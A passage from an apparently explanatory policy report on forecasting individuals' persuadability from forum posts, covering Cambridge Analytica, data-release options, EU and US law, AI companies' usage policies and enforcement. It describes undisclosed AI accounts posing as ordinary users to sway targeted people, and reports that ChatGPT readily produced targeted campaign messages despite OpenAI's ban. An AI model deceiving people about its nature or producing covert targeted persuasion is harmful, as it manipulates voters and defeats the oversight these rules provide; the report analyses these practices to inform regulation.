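In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, founded a company separate from his university work and repurposed a research app he already had on Facebook. Because the app was older, it could still collect data about its users' friends, which new apps could not do. Cambridge Analytica and its affiliate SCL Elections helped rewrite the app's terms of use and paid over $500,000 towards the project.

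The app asked participants to answer a survey and give it access to their Facebook data. After half of them refused access, the app began telling people that it would not download their names or other identifying information. It collected their Facebook IDs anyway. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people used the app, which also gathered data from 50 to 65 million of their friends.

Kogan's algorithm predicted personality from the pages people had liked, so it could score friends who had never taken the survey. His company then matched the scores to US voter records. Without that match, the scores would have had little value to Cambridge Analytica. The first contract left the original dataset with Kogan's company, but a 2015 addendum also gave SCL Elections and Cambridge Analytica the data used to train the algorithm.

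Facebook's rules prohibited app developers from passing on users' data in this way, but the company did not demand deletion until December 2015, after press reports. Kogan and SCL Elections certified that they had deleted the data, but the FTC found that other people or organisations still had it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, later found data in Gmail accounts and on various servers. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported evidence that people had shared data with another company and with the universities of Cambridge and Toronto. It could not always tell whether the data came from Kogan's app. It required the holders it contacted to certify deletion, although this remedy had failed before.

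The penalties came years after the transfers. Facebook paid £500,000 in Britain and agreed to pay $5 billion in the United States, where the FTC had accused it of deceiving users about their control over their data. Britain banned Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, from serving as a company director for seven years. The FTC also required Nix and Kogan to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. A data use agreement should include the same requirement, because a model can stay useful to a campaign after the original data is gone.

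There is much less evidence that any of this changed votes. The ICO found that the firm had built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools, and that some of its staff worried about their leaders' claims of influence. It found no involvement in the EU referendum beyond early enquiries about UK Independence Party data. The International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) quotes the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, describing the methods as "well recognised processes using commonly available technology", but its title is misleading because her letter criticises the firm's poor data practices.

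Writing before that letter, Hagendorff suggested that the world might have avoided harms such as election rigging if psychologists had not published the underlying research. The regulators' findings do not support such a strong claim, but neither regulator measured the effect on votes. Other inquiries had gaps too. At a UK Parliament hearing, an MP noted that a US Senate committee could not obtain the company's internal communications because the British authorities had seized them. Denham replied that the committee had never asked her office for them.

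The ICO's letter also states that AggregateIQ, an associated company that placed Facebook adverts for Vote Leave and other campaigns, had worked with voters "split into categories of persuadability". The letter does not explain how the categories were chosen, so it is not evidence that a campaign used forecasts from posting histories.

### Checking results without open release

When researchers withhold data, others cannot check it for mistakes. The possible overlap between Park and colleagues' validation and test sets came to light only because they published their counts, and finding out whether the sets do overlap requires the data. Defenders also need to know what is possible. Hagendorff reports that Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang used this argument to defend publishing a study that inferred sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They wrote that keeping it secret would deprive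 people of the chance to protect themselves.

That is a good argument for publishing a finding, but a weaker one for publishing the tool. John Leuner later replicated the study with data he collected himself, and he kept its source secret to reduce the risk to gay people. A replication with new data is also a stronger test than rerunning the original files.

When researchers do need the original material, *secure access* lets them use it without taking a copy. They log in to a protected server, run their analyses there and export only results that staff have checked. They can retrain the model, check test sets for overlap or replace a user's history with someone else's. A platform could use the same server to test ways of detecting targeted persuasion. Access decisions are the weak point. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* leaves them to its own research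 team, so a critic would need permission from the people being criticised. An independent committee with a deadline of, say, 30 days would be fairer.

*Group-level outputs* are enough when the claim is about groups. For *A mathematical model of vaccine hesitancy* (2025), agreements with Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University prevented the team from sharing individual survey responses, so it published the aggregated data and the code instead. Aggregated data would not be enough to check a claim that a model can forecast an individual's stance, because that requires individual histories.

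In that case, the project can ask a second team with no stake in the result to rerun the main experiments under the same agreement. The second team should be free to publish which results it could not reproduce. This takes time and money, and it leaves out researchers without the right connections. If a release would give a misuser almost nothing new, these drawbacks are not justified, and the project should publish, provided the people in the data are protected.

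Some teams may prefer to release a model in stages and watch for misuse. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2, releasing four increasingly large versions between February and November. It found little evidence of misuse, but Hagendorff doubts that its monitoring could detect plans that people kept private. Covert targeting would be at least as hard to detect, so a few months without detected misuse are weak evidence that the next stage is safe.

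The choices below assume that the platform permits the release, which Reddit's terms normally do not, even under a data use agreement.

| Item | Usual choice | When to choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and group totals | Publish | Remove details that point to one person or a very small group |
| Code | Publish the code for training and testing | Withhold tools that turn a username into a forecast |
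| Labelled posts | Give secure access | Publish if the writers agreed to it; limit responses to randomised messages to a second team |
| Trained weights | Host the model under an agreement | Publish if they add almost nothing to a general-purpose model; never share weights that estimate uplift |
| Individual scores | Keep within the team and delete after the study | Allow a second team to check them on the secure server |

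## Applying the rules on profiling, manipulation and political targeting

A campaign in the European Union may not use opinion forecasts made from forum posts to choose who sees its political adverts online. In the United States it usually may, as long as it labels the adverts. The EU's ban on manipulative AI covers little political persuasion, because it requires significant harm and does not protect people merely for being easy to sway. Undisclosed AI accounts break more rules than adverts do but are the hardest to trace.

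### The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists practices that have been illegal since 2 February 2025 (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two of the bans concern persuasion. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people.

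The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divide Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions. A case has to meet all of them:

1. *Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system.* The ban can therefore apply to a developer as well as a campaign. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, but a researcher who releases one for general use can lose that protection, and an open-source licence gives no exemption from Article 5. The Commission also expects developers to forbid banned uses in their terms and to take feasible precautions against misuse they can foresee.
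2. *The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.* One of the Commission's examples is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data, to the point of causing significant harm. A forecast that only selects recipients is not clearly a technique at all, so much depends on the message.
3. *The technique materially distorts behaviour.* It has to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Nobody needs to have intended this.
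4. *The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.* The main types are physical, psychological, financial and economic harm.

Uplift, the measure of persuadability, captures how far a message changes people's decisions, which is only half of the third condition. A regulator would also have to show that the message impaired their judgement. An accurate leaflet about pensions could have an uplift of 5 percentage points and still leave its readers better informed. The test normally considers the average member of the group that the system targets. If a campaign has selected people for their weak resistance, that average person is easier to mislead than the average voter, which could help the regulator's case.

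The fourth condition excludes most political persuasion. A changed vote is not a physical, psychological or financial injury to the voter, and the guidelines mainly treat wider damage to society as something that can accompany such injuries. They also recommend interpreting the bans narrowly because the fines are high. Article 5(1)(a) applies much more clearly to a chatbot that persuades a lonely person to hand over their savings, or pushes someone towards violence, than to one that secretly argues for a tax cut.

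### Whether being easily swayed is a protected vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) has the same conditions about use, distortion and harm, but does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the system exploits a vulnerability, rather than using a manipulative technique. The vulnerability must be due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so being easily swayed does not count by itself. The European Parliament's 2023 version of the ban included "known or predicted personality traits", which describes a persuadability score fairly well, but the final law omits those words.

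The European Commission gives poverty, migration status and heavy debt as examples of a "specific social or economic situation" under Article 5(1)(b). It excludes loneliness and grievances because anyone can experience them, though exploiting them may still count as a manipulative technique under Article 5(1)(a). A forecast that identifies lonely people whose opinions are likely to shift would therefore fall outside Article 5(1)(b), even if the message works because they are lonely.

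A persuadability score can stand in for a protected characteristic. The guidelines treat deliberate targeting through close proxies, such as the postcodes of poor areas, as possible exploitation. Suppose 60% of the accounts that a lender's model ranks as most persuadable belong to people in serious debt, compared with 10% of all accounts. If the lender knows this and uses the ranking to sell those people ruinous loans, it could break the law without recording anyone's debts. Reviewers should therefore check whether high scores are concentrated among children, older people, disabled people or people in poverty.

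Galli and Novelli see vulnerability as a feature of all human interaction with AI that varies with the system's design, and they suggest reading "specific social situation" broadly enough to include it. This would protect more of the people a forecast might single out. However, this reading conflicts with the Commission's view that the situation must involve membership of a recognisable social or economic group, and a company facing a large fine would have a strong argument against it.

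### Other parts of the AI Act

The Act also restricts social scoring, including rating people over time on their social behaviour or predicted characteristics. A score based on years of posts could qualify, but the ban applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or takes place in an unrelated setting. A city would probably break the law if it refused housing to users predicted to turn against the mayor, but probably not if it only sent them an advert. The Act also forbids inferring an individual's political opinions from biometric data, such as a face, but has no equivalent ban for posting histories.

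From 2 December 2027, developers of AI systems intended to influence elections or voting will have to manage risks, document their systems and provide for human oversight. Annex III of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, classes these systems as high-risk. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to that date, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. The amending law also added bans to Article 5, but they concern sexual images, not persuasion.

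It is unclear whether a forecast would count as high-risk. Annex III exempts systems whose output voters do not see directly, such as tools for campaign administration or logistics. Voters never see the forecasts about them, so a campaign could claim this exemption. A regulator could argue that choosing whom to persuade is not administration. The case for exempting a chatbot that uses someone's profile while talking to them is weaker, because that person sees its output. The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy groups, warns in *Intentionality Unlocked* that the Act may not protect elections well enough, because very few systems will meet the definition of high-risk.

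### EU rules on political advertising

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on political advertising fits opinion forecasts much better. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Under Article 18, a campaign may use personal data to target online political adverts only if:

- it, or whoever controls the data, collected the data from the person concerned
- that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent
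- the targeting involves no profiling with special categories of data, which include political opinions.

A forecast made from scraped political comments fails all three conditions. Even if someone consents and donates their posting history to a campaign, the ban on profiling with political opinions still applies. The rule therefore leaves almost no lawful way to use a stance forecast to target online political adverts.

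The regulation covers messages from political actors and their staff, and messages from anyone else that are designed to influence a vote or a law. It excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity. Parties can still send newsletters to members and subscribers if they do not use personal data to select among them. They can also use group-level research. For example, if a study finds many undecided people on a forum, a party may advertise to everyone who reads it, because it has not used personal data to pick individuals.

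Article 18 applies only online. If a campaign printed its list of people likely to change their opinions and sent canvassers to their homes, data protection law would still apply to the scores, but the regulation's targeting ban would not.

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) similarly bars all but the smallest platforms from showing political or commercial adverts based on profiling with special categories of data. For example, a platform may not target a lender's adverts using people's inferred health or beliefs. But a platform might not know how an advertiser chose its audience. If a campaign uploads a list of email addresses, the platform cannot tell from the list whether it came from a membership form or a model.

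### What US law covers

US federal law generally does not stop a private campaign from forecasting voters' opinions. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records that federal agencies may keep about how people exercise their right to free speech, with exceptions that include law enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that use data unfairly or deceptively, including companies that supply political campaigns, but generally not against the campaigns themselves. In 2024, the FTC accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling information about people's political activities that the company had inferred from their location.

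Federal election law mainly requires campaigns to say who paid for an advert. Online, this requirement applies to content that someone pays to place on another person's website or service. The law does not require the sponsor to explain why a particular person received the advert. It also generally does not cover posts that a campaign's own accounts publish for free, so an undisclosed AI account can post political arguments without a federal label.

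Before the 2024 election, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) considered new rules on AI deepfakes, which it hoped to finish by that summer (McLaughlin, 2024). In September 2024 it decided not to write any, and confirmed that the existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate applies whatever technology the sender uses. That ban covers a message falsely attributed to a candidate, but it does not cover praise for a candidate from an invented voter.

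Political texts are also lightly regulated. Federal law requires consent for texts sent with an autodialler, but in 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A campaign that texts a list of chosen people can usually avoid the rule.

State laws fill some of the gaps. Many states regulate AI-generated election adverts. Since 2019, California has made it illegal to mislead someone into thinking a bot is human in order to influence their vote, but it allows bots that clearly identify themselves. State privacy laws help less because they generally exclude publicly available information, seldom apply to campaigns, and often leave political opinions off their lists of sensitive data.

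State officials have mostly dealt with what an advert shows, not how the sender chose its audience. OPB (2026) reported in July on a former Oregon candidate who had to respond to state election officials about his AI-generated videos. He appeared ready to argue that the videos were too outrageous for anyone to believe. If he had sent honest videos to people a model predicted would be easy to sway, his choice of recipients would not have raised the question of whether the videos could deceive anyone.

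The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what US states can prohibit. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content on First Amendment grounds. A rule against using forecasts could face a similar challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that restricting the use of data for marketing can restrict speech.

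### The rules of AI companies and platforms

Some AI companies' rules are stricter than US law in some respects. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit political campaigning and profiling individuals based on their social behaviour or personal traits. Anthropic relaxed its broader ban on political uses in September 2025 but kept its bans on deceptive uses and voter targeting. A campaign that asked either company's models to score named forum users would break these terms.

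OpenAI's ban was easy to evade in early tests. In 2023, The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump and received one immediately, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. The Mozilla Foundation later produced personalised campaign adverts in about five minutes with an ordinary subscription. These tests are too old to establish how current models respond, but they show that a written ban can go largely unenforced.

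OpenAI has acted in more visible cases. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reports that OpenAI stopped FiscalNote, a Washington company, from promoting ChatGPT for political work, and was building a classifier to detect large volumes of campaign text. In January 2024, OpenAI shut down a chatbot supporting the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. *OpenAI Shuts Down ChatGPT Use in Bot Supporting Dean Phillips* (Yen, 2024) describes this as the company's first move against campaign use of its technology. A public chatbot with a candidate's name on it is much easier to find than a staff member who pastes voters' comments into a private account.

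The Washington Post reported in September 2026 that US candidates were paying for OpenAI subscriptions. The payments do not show whether campaigns used the tool to profile voters or for something much less risky, such as drafting press releases. In October, OpenAI set up an election "war room" to look for breaches of its terms, according to *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026). OpenAI can monitor only its own services, and a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no records with an AI company.

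Platforms can refuse to carry political adverts. Google and Meta stopped carrying them in the EU in autumn 2025, complaining that the new regulation was too difficult to apply. In the United States, Google limits the targeting of election adverts to broad details such as age, gender and location. In 2022, Meta removed targeting categories based on political beliefs but continued to let advertisers upload their own lists, which can include people selected using a model's predictions.

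Platforms also forbid most unauthorised scraping, but usually by contract. In a dispute between LinkedIn and the analytics company hiQ, a US appeals court found in 2022 that collecting public profiles probably did not break the federal anti-hacking law. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. A platform can therefore sue a scraper for breach of contract, but its users may have no claim of their own.

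### One campaign and three routes to the voter

Suppose a political party scores 50,000 users of a public forum on how likely they are to change their stance on immigration, then selects the 2,000 with the highest scores. It can reach them through paid adverts, direct messages or undisclosed AI accounts. In the EU, scoring the users already involves processing their political opinions, so the party needs a legal basis even if it never contacts anyone. In the United States, it has probably broken the forum's terms but no general federal law.

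*Paid adverts.* To advertise to these people elsewhere, the party has to match their usernames to names or email addresses. Tests by Lermen and colleagues suggest this would cost a few dollars per person. In the EU, Article 18 forbids the targeting, and the DSA forbids platforms from showing adverts based on the profiles. In the United States, the party can upload the list to a platform that accepts it and add the required label. Recipients will learn who paid for the advert, but not that a model predicted they would change their minds.

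The party could message users directly, either on the forum or by text or email once it knows who they are. The EU regulation covers political messages sent by any means, so its online targeting rules should apply to these messages. Article 26(3) of the DSA does not apply, because no platform is showing a paid advert. In the United States, OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) describes a company offering campaigns "a trained AI employee" that can answer voters' questions by text. Such a system can also record voters' concerns, which would give the party better data than the forum posts did. US law places few other limits on a party that signs its messages honestly and follows the rules on texting.

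The party could run undisclosed AI accounts that pose as ordinary users and reply whenever one of the 2,000 people posts, without needing anyone's real name. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has required developers since August 2026 to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Hiding the sponsor also breaks the rules on political advertising. The accounts are deceptive enough for Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, but a regulator would still have to prove significant harm. California's bot law applies if the accounts mislead people in that state. The forum can also ban the accounts.

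| Rule | Paid adverts | Direct messages | Undisclosed AI accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation bans | Rarely apply to honest adverts | Rarely apply to honest messages | Apply only if significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, disclosure of AI | Covers some AI-made content, such as deepfakes | Applies if a chatbot holds the conversation | Breached |
| EU political advertising regulation | Breached | Breached if the messages are sent online | Breached |
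| DSA, Article 26(3) | Platform may not show them | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| US federal election law | Requires a label | Usually little restriction | Usually no label for unpaid posts |
| California bot law | Does not apply | Applies to a bot that hides its identity | Breached |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Breached if the party uses its models | Breached if the party uses its models | Breached if the party uses its models |

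The table does not show how likely the rules are to be enforced. An advert leaves a payment record and often appears in a public archive, and recipients of direct messages can save them and complain. The AI accounts leave the fewest clues about who runs them, and the moderators of r/ChangeMyView learned of the Zurich experiment only when the researchers told them. Regulators also often cannot collect fines from foreign operators. OpenAI found the network behind the data-centre posts on X, which had gained little attention according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). But a company can close an account far more easily than a European regulator can collect a fine from its owner.

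### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have announced a fine under either of the AI Act's manipulation bans. Anyone can complain to the national authorities that enforce the bans, but someone who receives a tailored message may have no reason to suspect that a model selected it. The stronger precedents come from data protection and platform law.

In 2024, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target EU users by their LinkedIn group membership, after campaigners complained that groups could reveal special categories of data and the Commission asked the company for information. LinkedIn made the change without a finding that it had broken the DSA. The forum case is similar, because a person's choice of groups can reveal their politics even if they never state them.

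In the same year, the EU's data protection supervisor reprimanded the European Commission over an advertising campaign on X. The campaign promoted a proposed law against child sexual abuse material and used political keywords to select its audience in the Netherlands. The case shows that political profiling can break the law even when the advertiser is a public body with a respectable aim, though a reprimand is a mild penalty.

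The closest precedent for scoring individuals is the case of Austria's postal service, which used demographic data to estimate the party preferences of millions of Austrians. The data protection authority fined it €18 million in 2019, but a court later annulled the fine on procedural grounds. A man who was offended by the party affinity assigned to him brought a separate claim for compensation. In his case, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of data protection law entitles a person to compensation only if they show damage, however minor.

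In the United States, the clearest penalty was for deception. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million for calls to New Hampshire voters in January 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice. The case rested on misleading caller ID information. The same charge would not have applied if Kramer had used a forecast of opinion shifts to choose which voters to call and then called them honestly.

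### Banning the scores or banning deception

The European Data Protection Supervisor called in 2022 for a complete ban on political microtargeting. A ban on scoring individuals would go further, because it would apply before anyone sent a message. Its main advantage is that it would also cover the use of scores for repression, which a rule against deceptive messages would miss. Scores are also easier to investigate in one respect, because a regulator can inspect a company's database but may never see thousands of private messages.

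Supporters of a narrower rule argue that deception is what makes targeting wrong. Canvassers have long noted which voters seem undecided, and supporters of a broad ban would have to explain why a model's estimate is unacceptable when a volunteer's is not. A broad ban could also stop a health service from finding people with unanswered questions about vaccines. In the United States, a law against fraud is easier to defend in court than one against using lawful information to choose an audience.

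The comparison with canvassers is weaker than it seems, because voters can refuse to tell a canvasser what they think, while a model can score tens of thousands of people who never spoke to the campaign. The objection about useful research is stronger, but an exemption could meet it if the researchers keep individual scores within the team and use them only for the research.

Current forecasts are so inaccurate that campaigns gain little from the scores. A ban would therefore prevent little persuasion, but it would also take little away from campaigns. The case for a ban depends more on preventing repression, leaks and wrongful labels than on protecting elections. A workable ban would stop campaigns, data brokers and public authorities from scoring identifiable people's likely opinion shifts or persuadability without their consent. Undisclosed AI accounts would still need a separate rule,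 because they can deceive people without scoring anyone.
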